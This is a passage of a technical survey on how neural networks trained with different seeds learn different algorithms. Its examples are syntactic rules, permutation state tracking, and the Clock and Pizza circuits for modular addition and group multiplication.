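In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied how the training data affect this variation. They trained 50 seeds on each version of the dataset. The versions differed only in the statements to be copied. Some were center-embedded, meaning that a relative clause interrupts the main clause, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Others were right-branching, with any relative clause at the end.

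When the training data contained no center-embedded statements, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that learned the main-clause rule. When all the statements were center-embedded, the models strongly favored that rule. All of them answered every familiar question correctly, so the copied statements affected which rule the models learned without directly demonstrating it.

Small changes to the mixture had large effects. When Qin and colleagues made 1% of the copied statements right-branching, the median score fell sharply. When 99% were right-branching, the models consistently moved the first auxiliary and scored 0%. But with no center-embedded statements left, the models scored about 25%, as expected from random guessing among four auxiliaries. Apparently a model must see some subjects with relative clauses before it applies either rule to them.

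Many runs never settled on a rule. Their accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect while their accuracy on unfamiliar ones rose and fell throughout training. Qin and colleagues measured this instability with total variation, the average change in OOD accuracy from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next:

$$\text{TV}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left|\text{Acc}_t-\text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|.$$

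Here $\text{Acc}_t$ is the OOD accuracy at checkpoint $t$, and $|T|$ is the number of checkpoints. Qin and colleagues saved about 150 checkpoints, one every 2,000 steps for 300,000 steps. A run that jumps once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of about 0.7 percentage points. A run that alternates between 40% and 60% at every checkpoint has a total variation of 20 points. Repeated swings therefore raise the measure much more than a single change of rule does.

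Across five mixtures of statements, every stable run ended at 0% or 100%. When one type of statement dominated, most runs settled on the rule it favored. More runs oscillated when the mixture was more balanced. With 10% right-branching statements, the stable runs divided between the two rules, even though only the seed differed. Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second task, changing a verb from past to present tense.

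This result doesn't follow from the measure alone, since a run that stayed at 50% would have a total variation of zero. Qin and colleagues found stable runs that followed neither rule when the copied statements were not varied enough. Using only center-embedded statements, they measured variety by counting distinct syntax trees (diagrams of how the words in a sentence group together). With fewer than 5 trees, models were stable but applied the main-clause rule only to sentence structures resembling those they had seen. With 5 to 20 trees, many runs oscillated. With 50 or more, they reliably settled on the main-clause rule. Stability is therefore evidence of a general rule only when the data are varied enough to prevent memorization.

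Some differences in the final rule may be differences in timing. On the original dataset, every run fell to 0% on unfamiliar questions around the time its training loss levelled off. If training had stopped then, all the runs would have seemed to follow the same rule. They separated only afterwards, many with large swings, and for some seeds the swings continued even as the weight updates shrank. The final score of an oscillating run therefore depends on which checkpoint a researcher tests.

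For their second set of models, Li and colleagues trained 79 transformers using Qin and colleagues' procedure. Each has six layers, eight heads per layer and about 19 million weights, and all answered the familiar questions perfectly after 300,000 steps. The models differ essentially only in their seeds, so depth and weight decay can't explain differences between them, though they can among the bracket models.

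Li and colleagues scored these 79 models by the average probability each gave to the main clause's auxiliary, instead of counting correct first words. Their published figures imply that 53 of the 79 scored above 50%. But a model could average 50% either by being undecided about every sentence or by confidently applying one rule to half the sentences and another rule to the rest.

### Whether a run follows one rule

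The sharp clusters in these experiments suggest that each run learns one rule or another, not a blend. The 66 bracket models at exactly 0% and the First-Symbol models with their matching answers support this view. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, stable runs ended at one extreme or the other. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports similar clusters in addition, where models trained with different seeds often divide into a group that handles longer numbers well and a group that handles them poorly.

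The evidence for the categorical view is weaker away from the extremes. Most two-layer bracket models only approximated Nested, and nearly half of all bracket transformers never settled by Li and colleagues' standard. Qin and colleagues state that their results were clearly bimodal only after they excluded unstable runs. That exclusion is reasonable for a study of what models learn when they settle on a rule, but it removes many of the runs that could count against the categorical view.

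However, an intermediate score does not prove that a model has blended two rules. First-Symbol is a definite rule that scores 55%. Another fixed rule would be to reject a bracket string only if its depth falls to −2 or lower. Among strings with $m$ brackets of each kind, $\binom{2m}{m+k}$ reach depth $-k$ at some point. For strings of 20 symbols, 167,960 reach −1 and are therefore not nested, and 125,970 of those also reach −2, so a model following this rule would score exactly 75%. Detecting such a rule requires checking which strings the model rejects and whether it keeps rejecting the same ones as training continues. The oscillating question models fail the second test because their answers keep changing.

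Ahuja and colleagues found evidence that one model can contain mechanisms for both rules. They took a partly trained question model that scored 30% on unfamiliar questions and searched for attention heads to remove, without changing the remaining weights. Removing one set of heads left a network that scored 100% on those questions, while removing another left a network that scored 0% but still answered the familiar questions perfectly. They could find both kinds of network through most of training, even after the full model began to favor the main clause's auxiliary.

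Ahuja and colleagues used 100 of the unfamiliar questions to choose which heads to keep, so their search might have created the behaviour it was meant to detect. This is less likely because the search failed on models with random weights, and because it found no group of heads that moved the first auxiliary after they added training examples that ruled that behaviour out. But in models with only one head per layer, the search usually found neither group, although the full models averaged about 70% on unfamiliar questions. Two competing groups of heads therefore can't explain every intermediate score.

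When a model contains both mechanisms, its score depends on how strongly each one influences the answer. Similarly, the BERT models discussed earlier perform the same steps but give different weight to evidence about word order. A question model that scores 0% and one that scores 100% clearly follow different rules, but they could still contain similar pairs of circuits and differ mainly in which circuit has more influence on the answer.

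## Tracking permutations: two ways to compute the same state

In the bracket-string and English-question tasks, the correct answer was ambiguous for some inputs, so runs could follow different rules. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses a task where every input has one correct answer. A model reads 100 instructions for rearranging three or five objects and gives the current arrangement after each one. Runs that learned the task still fell into two groups, which computed the same answers through different intermediate quantities.

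Tracking permutations is a state tracking problem, like following a chess game or the variables in a program, because the current state depends on every earlier step. Many such problems can be translated into rearranging five objects, so this task is a useful stand-in for them.

### Composition and parity

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed number of objects. Three objects have six permutations, which form the set $S_3$, and five objects have 120, which form $S_5$. Carrying out one permutation after another amounts to a single permutation, their composition. Here are four instructions applied to the arrangement ABC:

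| Step | Instruction | Arrangement afterwards | Parity of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two | BAC | odd |
| 2 | Move the last to the front | CBA | even |
| 3 | Swap the last two | CAB | odd |
| 4 | Swap the first two | ACB | odd |

The four steps turn ABC into ACB, so their composition is "swap the last two". The order of the steps matters, because doing step 2 before step 1 would give ACB after two steps instead of CBA.

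A permutation is even if it takes an even number of two-object swaps and odd if it takes an odd number. Moving the last object to the front takes two swaps, so it is even. To find the parity of a whole sequence, one counts the odd instructions:

$$\epsilon(s_t)=\sum_{i\le t}\epsilon(a_i)\ \bmod 2,$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th instruction, $s_t$ is the composition of the first $t$, and $\epsilon$ is 0 for even and 1 for odd. The example has three odd instructions, so the final arrangement must be one of the three odd ones: BAC, CBA or ACB. Parity narrows the possibilities from 6 to 3 in $S_3$, and from 120 to 60 in $S_5$.

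Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each set and trained on 90% of them. Most of their models started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model with 160 million weights, already trained on a large collection of text. They also used GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, and trained copies of both architectures from random weights. These networks are much larger than the bracket models, but the task is simple enough that the researchers could write down possible algorithms in advance and check which one a trained model resembled.

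### The associative algorithm

Composition is associative, so the grouping of neighbouring steps doesn't affect the result:

$$a_1a_2a_3a_4=(a_1a_2)(a_3a_4).$$

A model can therefore combine steps 3 and 4 before it has computed the arrangement they will act on. In the example, steps 1 and 2 together swap the first and last objects, and steps 3 and 4 together move the last object to the front. Applying these two combined steps to ABC gives CBA and then ACB, the same result as before.

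The associative algorithm repeats this at every layer. Let $h_{t,l}$ be what the vector at position $t$ represents after layer $l$. It starts as the instruction itself, $h_{t,0}=a_t$, and each layer joins two neighbouring blocks:

$$h_{t,l}=h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\;h_{t,\,l-1}.$$

After one layer, each vector represents the last two instructions, after two layers the last four, and after $l$ layers the last $2^l$. Positions near the start cover all their earlier instructions in fewer layers, then carry the finished answer forward. Six layers cover 64 steps and seven cover 128, so a sequence of 100 needs seven layers. The method is like adding a list of numbers in neighbouring pairs. Most of the intermediate quantities describe what a block of instructions would do to any arrangement of the objects, rather than a particular arrangement.

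### The parity-associative algorithm

The parity-associative algorithm splits the answer into two parts. Early layers find the parity at every position by counting odd instructions, which takes the same number of layers however long the sequence is. Meanwhile, the model computes the remaining information, which Li, Guo and Andreas call the parity complement, by joining blocks that double in length. The clerk could do something similar by counting the odd numbers on the sheet to find whether the total is odd or even, then working out the rest of the total by adding in pairs.

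Suppose the complement records where object C is. After the four steps above, C is in the middle, so the order is either ACB or BCA. The parity is odd and BCA is even, so the order is ACB.

Parity is the natural thing to compute first because it doesn't depend on the order of the permutations. Zhang and Li (2026) proved in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* that, for sequences of three or more permutations in $S_3$ or $S_5$, parity is the only information about the final state that a model can always recover from just how many times each permutation appears.

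The complement varies more from run to run. In the $S_3$ models that used parity, the vectors for the six states formed a triangular prism, with the even states on one triangle and the odd states on the other. The edges between the triangles paired each even state with an odd one, but the pairing differed across models, so two runs can both use the parity-associative algorithm and still divide the remaining information differently. In an $S_5$ model, Li, Guo and Andreas could identify only part of the complement, in which the vectors formed four clusters according to the position of the first object.

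Li, Guo and Andreas also left open how a model combines the complements of two blocks, and the example shows why this is difficult. Suppose the first block moves C to the middle, but the complement of the second block records only where that block sends an object from the last place. This isn't enough to determine where C ends up. The second block's parity would determine it, but then the model would have to track parities for separate blocks as well as for the whole sequence. Li, Guo and Andreas suspect that trained models do something more brittle, perhaps relying partly on memorization.

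### Why not one step at a time, or all at once?

The most obvious method is to update the arrangement after every instruction, as in the table above. But each update needs the result of the previous one, so a 12-layer model that makes one update per layer could handle only 12 of the 100 steps. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this as a basic limit of the architecture, except when updates combine into a single function, as permutations do.

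At the other extreme, a model could compute the whole answer in a fixed number of layers. This is possible in principle for $S_3$. Every permutation of three objects is a rotation by 0, 1 or 2 places, possibly followed by a flip, and each flip reverses the direction of the rotations after it. A model could count the flips before each step to find the direction of its rotation, then add the signed rotations and take the remainder after dividing by 3. No such method is known for $S_5$. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can track $S_5$ over arbitrarily long inputs.

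Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of either the step-by-step method or the fixed-depth method for $S_3$. The absence of the first is unsurprising at this depth. The absence of the second is an empirical finding, since the models had enough layers for it and some already computed parity, its first half. Joining neighbouring blocks is at least an efficient compromise. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) showed that a simple two-layer network needs a width that grows exponentially with sequence length, whereas a deeper network can multiply neighbouring pairs using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically. They constructed the deeper network by hand, so the solution exists, but their result doesn't show that training will find it.

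### How to tell the two algorithms apart

To trace how information moves through a model, Li, Guo and Andreas used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal vectors with vectors from a different input. They took pairs of sequences that differed only in the first instruction and so had different final states. They ran the model on one sequence (the corrupted one), replaced the vectors at the first $t$ positions of one layer with those from the other (the clean one), and measured how far the answer moved towards the clean answer:

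$$\text{NLD}=\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

LD is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean answer, and 0 means it had no effect.

Suppose a model applies the associative algorithm to eight instructions. Before the first layer, restoring position 1 is enough, because only that position differs. After one layer, position 2 carries the first instruction's effect on the final answer, because it holds the first pair. After two layers, position 4 carries that effect, and after three, position 8 holds the complete answer. The prefix the researcher has to restore therefore doubles in length with each layer.

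A model using the parity-associative algorithm shows the same doubling when the two sequences end in states of the same parity. When the parities differ, an intermediate zone appears. The early layers have already passed the corrupted parity to the last position, so restoring earlier positions can correct the complement but not the parity. In the example, such a model would answer BCA instead of ACB. Li, Guo and Andreas confirmed that patching in this zone produced answers with the wrong parity.

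The second test used linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a quantity, here the state or its parity, from a model's internal vectors. Under the associative algorithm, a probe for the state should succeed on about $2^l$ of the 100 positions after layer $l$, or 16 after four layers, 32 after five and 64 after six. Both groups of models showed roughly this exponential growth. But a probe for the parity succeeded in early layers in one group, and only at the final layer or not at all in the other.

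A linear probe for parity can fail on a model that represents the exact state, even though the state determines the parity. The probe works only if some direction in the model's vectors separates even permutations from odd ones, and a model that never uses parity need not arrange its vectors that way.

Attention patterns were a third kind of evidence. The models that computed parity early had parity heads, which attend mainly to odd instructions. Li, Guo and Andreas scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd instructions than to even ones. Finally, they measured the sequence length at which each model's accuracy fell below 98%, both for the state and for its parity.

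| Test | Associative models | Parity-associative models |
|---|---|---|
| Patching, when the parities differ | the prefix needed doubles with each layer | an intermediate zone restores everything but the parity |
| Linear probe for parity | succeeds at the last layer or never | succeeds in early layers |
| Highest parity-head score, $S_3$ | 3.3% | 90.1% |
| Highest parity-head score, $S_5$ | 5.9% | 83.6% |
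| Accuracy falls below 98% | at the same length for state and parity | at a shorter length for the state than for parity |

Patching and probing always put a model in the same group. That agreement matters because patching shows which vectors affect the answer, while probing shows what information they contain.

Li, Guo and Andreas nevertheless describe these signatures as "necessary, but not sufficient" for the two algorithms. Any model using one of the algorithms would show its signatures, but so could a model using some other procedure with the same flow of information. For instance, the attention patterns of the associative models resembled a tree that joins neighbouring blocks, but with redundant and crossing branches. The researchers suspect that several trees overlap. There is strong evidence that the two groups compute different things, but weaker evidence that each group follows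 its idealized algorithm exactly.

### What decides the outcome

Runs that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different algorithms. Li, Guo and Andreas also varied the architecture, model size and starting weights, using up to 12 data orders. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they were not. Model size made little difference.

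A researcher who analyzed one GPT-2 model and assumed the next used the same algorithm would have been wrong about half the time. The seed matters less for Pythia because its starting point already favors one outcome. The two architectures differ in several ways, including how they encode position and whether attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel, and the experiments don't show which difference is responsible.

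Short preliminary tasks could override these tendencies. When Li, Guo and Andreas first trained models to predict only whether the final state was even or odd, the models later learned the parity-associative algorithm. This worked even on pretrained Pythia, which otherwise favored the associative algorithm. Adding a second loss that trained an early layer to represent parity had the same effect.

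Training models first to predict the next item in artificial documents made of $S_3$ permutations pushed them the other way. Each document mixed four "topics", each favoring certain permutations, much as an article about cooking favors certain words. Models trained this way always learned the associative algorithm afterwards. It isn't obvious why, since the documents contain nothing about composing permutations. The extra training alone can't be the reason, because training first on documents of uniformly random permutations didn't change the proportion of models that learned each algorithm.

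A fourth intervention failed. Li, Guo and Andreas expected parity to be less useful on short sequences, so they trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 instructions, then the first 25, then the first 50, and finally all 100. Two models learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one, about the same division as before.

### Early errors reveal the algorithm

The two groups separate early in training. In models that end up with the associative algorithm, accuracy improves on the state and its parity together, first on short sequences and then on longer ones. The other models first learn the parity across all 100 positions, and only then extend their accuracy on the exact state. Li, Guo and Andreas could therefore classify a run from its errors alone after 10,000 training steps, and they used this method, not a full analysis of every model, to count how often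 each algorithm appeared.

State accuracy alone would be a poor measure of what a model has learned. A model that tracks only the parity of an $S_5$ state is right about the state one time in 60, and a model that guesses at random is right one time in 120. Both state accuracies are close to zero, but parity accuracy is 100% for the first model and 50% for the second.

Such a split appeared among seeds in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), which tested small transformers on $S_5$ without letting them write out intermediate steps. With some seeds, the models learned the parity and scored between 1.5% and 2.0%, close to the 1.7% expected from parity alone. With the others, they scored between 0.7% and 1.0%, close to the 0.8% expected from guessing. Models learned the parity only when they had to give the state after every instruction, as in the experiments of Li, Guo and Andreas.

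Learning parity first doesn't guarantee that a model will go on to learn to track the exact state. Zhang and Li trained five four-layer transformers on $S_5$ from different random weights, and beyond a short initial stretch of the sequence, all five ended up tracking parity and almost nothing else. They also trained one model on the 24 permutations of four objects for five million updates. By the end it tracked the exact state for only 9 steps. At positions 17 to 100 it got the parity right 99.67% of the time, but in those cases it picked the exact state only 8.28% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the 12 permutations with that parity.

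The models' depth may be part of the reason. If each layer joins two blocks, four layers can cover at most 16 steps, so the associative algorithm could not have handled sequences of 100. Whatever the cause, the models' accuracy closely matches what they could work out by counting. Besides the permutations of three, four and five objects, Zhang and Li tested the 12 even permutations of four objects, which fall into three classes of four that a model can tell apart without knowing the order of the steps. One of their models identified the class 99.96% of the time and the exact state 24.98% of the time. The 60 even permutations of five objects have no such classes, and the models did no better than chance on them.

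Learning stages varied more among recurrent networks. Zhang and Li trained three LSTMs on $S_5$ with different seeds and recorded how many candidate states remained at each stage. One run narrowed them to 60, then 10, then 2. Another narrowed them to 60, then 4. The third narrowed them to 24, then 6, then 2 before it learned to track the state exactly, with no observed stage at which it tracked only the parity.

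### What the choice costs on longer sequences

Both kinds of model are accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy drops steeply. Associative models learn faster, reach a lower loss, and generally stay accurate on longer sequences. As sequences get longer, parity-associative models get the exact state wrong before they get the parity wrong, which suggests that the complement is the weak part of the algorithm.

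The five runs that trained on gradually longer sequences show the difference most directly. After training on sequences of 25 instructions, all five models tracked both the state and its parity perfectly at that length, so their scores did not distinguish the two types. When the length increased to 50, the associative models could already handle it, but the parity-associative ones could not.

Models trained to sort divide in a similar way, but the results are a reason not to prefer one kind of solution in general. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 numbers, changing the initial weights but not the order of the data. Removing the second attention layer had no effect on accuracy in some models, but in the others it reduced the share of correctly sorted lists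 to almost zero. Only the models that needed both layers could sort much longer lists.

The reason is that longer lists drawn from the same range have smaller gaps between neighbouring values, and the models that relied on one attention layer couldn't sort consecutive integers even in short lists. Such lists were too rare in training to affect their scores. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained models to find the smallest number instead, the pattern reversed, and the models that didn't need the second attention layer did better on long lists. So neither the simpler nor the more elaborate algorithm always works better on longer inputs.

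It is also uncertain how far the permutation results extend to ordinary language. In the conference version of their paper, Li, Guo and Andreas rewrote the $S_3$ task as sentences such as "Swap positions 2 and 3." A pretrained Pythia model showed the parity-associative pattern, while one trained from random weights looked more like the associative algorithm. This reverses the tendency on the symbolic task, but there was only one model of each kind, so the seed could account for the reversal.

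Language models not trained on permutations may not build up a full state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested CodeLlama-13B, a model trained largely on computer code, on descriptions of objects moving between boxes. When the model was about to answer a question about one box, a probe could read that box's contents from the model's last vector, but not the contents of all the boxes. The model seems to gather the relevant changes only once it knows which box the question is about, a strategy that differs from both permutation algorithms.

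## Modular addition and group multiplication: when two circuits are one algorithm

Li, Guo and Andreas could sort their permutation models into two groups because they had written down two algorithms beforehand. It is often harder to tell whether two descriptions are of different algorithms or of one algorithm implemented by different circuits. Researchers have argued about this most over networks that learn modular addition, in which two numbers are added and the remainder is kept after division by a fixed number $p$. With $p=12$ this is clock arithmetic, where 10 + 3 = 1.

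### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers on modular addition with $p=59$, which gives 3,481 pairs of inputs. They described two algorithms, both of which begin by placing each number on a circle:

$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

The whole number $k$, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind around the circle as they run from 0 to $p$. With $p=12$ and $k=1$, the circle is an ordinary clock face.

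The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. It uses identities such as

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$

which require multiplying a number that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this, because it multiplies what it copies by a proportion that itself depends on the input. The network then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score, called a logit, and picks the highest:

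$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. Doubling the angle of that line gives the angle of the answer. The network can do the doubling with absolute values, since $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ordinary feed-forward neurons compute absolute values easily. The resulting score has an extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre:

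$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

On a clock face, the two formulas give these scores to the right answer and to the runner-up, which is one hour away:

| Pair | Answer | Difference | Clock scores | Pizza scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 and 0.87 | 0.97 and 0.84 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 7 | 1.00 and 0.87 | 0.26 and 0.22 |
| 10 and 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.00 and 0.87 | 0 and 0 |

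The midpoints of the first two pairs both lie in the direction of 15 degrees, which doubles to 30 degrees, or one o'clock. But 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The Pizza algorithm can't add such a pair using this circle alone. With $p=59$, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are.

Networks get around this by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza model, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three. After they isolated each of its three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the model's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

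Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling step by listing the feed-forward block's output for every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this shows what the block computes but not how. They did, however, trace the step through the weights of a simpler network without attention.

### Two measures for sorting models

Zhong and colleagues wanted to classify many runs without taking each one apart, so they turned the differences between the formulas into two measures.

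Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the two inputs. Write $Q_{abc}$ for the score of answer $c$ on inputs $a$ and $b$. The measure is the average, over a set $S$ of such triples, of the cosine similarity between two gradients:

$$s_g=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\text{sim}\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right).$$

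A Pizza model first adds the two vectors, so the same small change to either one has the same effect, and $s_g$ is near 1. In a Clock model, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other, so the gradients usually differ.

Distance irrelevance uses only the scores of the right answers. Let $L_{i,j}$ be that score for inputs $i$ and $j$. The measure groups the pairs by their difference $d$ and compares the spread within groups to the overall spread:

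$$q=\frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_d \text{std}_i\,(L_{i,i+d})}{\text{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}.$$

If the score depends only on the difference between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts, every pair in a group has the same score and $q$ is 0. If the difference has little effect, $q$ is close to 1.

| Model | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza example | 99.4% | 0.17 |
| Clock example | 33.4% | 0.85 |

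Zhong and colleagues treat values of $q$ below about 0.4 as typical of Pizza and higher values as typical of Clock. When the measures conflict, they rely on low distance irrelevance to identify Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity only to rule out Clock.

### What the seed did and what the settings did

Most of the evidence on the Clock and the Pizza concerns changes to the architecture, though the two are often cited as proof that identical training can produce different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues varied an attention rate $\alpha$, which mixes the model's own attention pattern ($\alpha=1$) with a constant one that gives every position the same weight ($\alpha=0$). Low rates mostly gave Pizza models and high rates mostly gave Clock models. The attention rate at which the results shifted from Pizza to Clock was higher for wider models. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to width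 strengthening a model's linear layers more than its attention.

Each run in these experiments had its own randomly drawn attention rate, and in some experiments its own width. The results therefore show the effect of these settings well, but not how often two seeds disagree at the same setting. Each update used the whole training set, so the order of the examples could not matter, and the initial weights were the main remaining source of randomness.

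The closest evidence of a seed effect comes from models with normal attention and a width of 1,024. Zhong and colleagues got a clear Pizza model at this setting, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156, "after several tries". They don't report the number of tries or what the other runs learned.

Many runs fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer models and 6% to 12% of the models with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Other models arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), however, calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity and cites seven studies that found it. The share of models with circular embeddings may therefore depend heavily on the training settings and on how strictly a researcher defines a circle.

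### Group multiplication and its representations

The experiments of Chughtai and colleagues are more informative about differences between seeds. The researchers trained networks on group multiplication, of which modular addition is one case. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. One element must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. For example, the permutations of five objects form the group $S_5$ under composition.

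Here the network receives two permutations, not a sequence of 100, and must output their composition. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a version in which the network trains on a random 40% of the 14,400 pairs and must predict the compositions of the other 8,640.

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. On a 12-hour clock, the matrix for 3 could be a rotation by 90 degrees and the matrix for 10 a rotation by 300 degrees. Together they rotate by 390 degrees, which is the same as rotating by 30 degrees, and that is the matrix for 1. Each frequency gives another representation of the same numbers.

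$S_5$ has six irreducible representations of several sizes, besides the trivial one that assigns 1 to every permutation. A representation is irreducible if no change of coordinates breaks it into smaller ones. The sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones, so it records only parity. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and distinguishes all 120 permutations.

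Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks compute group products in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c=ab$.

For modular addition, the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is twice the Clock score. For the standard representation of $S_5$, the trace is one less than the number of objects that $c$ and the right answer send to the same place. The right answer therefore scores 4, an answer with two objects swapped scores 2, and one that misplaces all five scores −1.

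The networks differed in which representations they used. Chughtai and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network on $S_5$ with 50 seeds. The sign and standard representations appeared most often. Another four-dimensional representation and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, at about equal rates, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most runs used two representations, but some used more.

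Simplicity explains only part of this pattern. The sign representation is the smallest, and networks consistently learned it early. But they favored the standard representation over its four-dimensional alternative, which gives better performance for the same total weight size. Some networks learned five-dimensional representations, although a four-dimensional one is enough to solve the task.

Chughtai and colleagues then compared feed-forward networks and transformers on seven groups, using four seeds for each. Every network seemed to follow the three steps, but which representations the networks learned, how many, and in what order varied across runs. They therefore accepted weak universality (networks share general principles) but not strong universality (networks learn the same features and circuits).

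How much the seed can affect what a network learns depends on the architecture. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report that networks with a single hidden layer and fixed input codes learn all the available frequencies for modular addition, so two such networks can't differ in which frequencies they contain. Networks with trainable embeddings or more layers learn only a handful, and chance can affect which ones. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves a related result: in infinitely wide networks trained on certain groups where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, the neurons spread evenly over all the nontrivial representations. The theorem doesn't cover $S_5$, where order does matter.

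### The coset reply

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) analyzed networks trained on permutations and concluded instead that the networks track cosets and do not multiply matrices.

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations in $S_5$ that leave the fifth object in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same element of the group gives a coset. The subgroup in this example divides $S_5$ into five cosets of 24 permutations, one for each place the fifth object can end up.

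Combining cosets requires no matrices. Suppose permutation $a$ moves the fifth object to place 2, and $b$ moves whatever is in place 2 to place 4. Then $a$ followed by $b$ moves the fifth object to place 4, which narrows the answer from 120 permutations to 24. A few more facts of this kind determine the permutation completely.

Much of the evidence that networks multiply matrices is also compatible with their using cosets. Apart from a constant, any quantity that depends only on where a permutation sends one object is a linear combination of entries in the standard representation's matrices. Chughtai and colleagues found that the sign and standard representations accounted for essentially all of their main network's embeddings. We would expect this from a network that looked up matrices, but also from one that tracked parity and the places of individual objects.

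The evidence for the multiplication step is weaker. In the neurons associated with the standard representation, the product $\rho(ab)$ explained 11% of the variance, the separate inputs explained 77%, and 12% was unexplained. Removing the product's directions raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. The network clearly relies on information about $ab$ in those directions, but the experiment doesn't show that it computes this information by multiplying matrices.

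### Are the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues argue that cosets, Clocks and Pizzas all fit one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says you can recover a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers with no common factors. On a clock face, the hours with remainder 1 after division by 3 are 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the hours with remainder 2 after division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Each set is a coset, and only 10 is in both.

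Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller divisor except 1, and this exact method is not available. But a circle can group numbers approximately. With $k=17$, neighbours on the circle are 7 apart, so 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 lie close together. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. A neuron tuned to one part of the circle responds to the numbers there, and combining a few frequencies gives one answer a higher score than the rest.

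They tested this account on feed-forward networks and transformers with one to four layers. In most settings, they could replace the neurons with simple waves fitted to the neurons' inputs, and the network still got every answer right. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of $p$, as they had predicted. When they set $p$ to 66, which is not prime, the networks favored frequencies that produce exact cosets.

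The shared template, however, requires only several frequencies and neurons that pick out approximate cosets. It does not specify how a network combines two angles. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the template to breadth-first search, an algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. Under their result, the Clock and the Pizza could still be different procedures at a finer level.

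Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the finer difference is mostly absent too. They model the input to a first-layer neuron as

$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R),$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are the neuron's phase shifts for the two numbers. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the neurons of one frequency together carry only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the Pizza's midpoint apart from a factor of 2. If the shifts are independent, the neurons carry both positions separately. Neither case gives the Clock's circle, on which all pairs with the same sum share a point.

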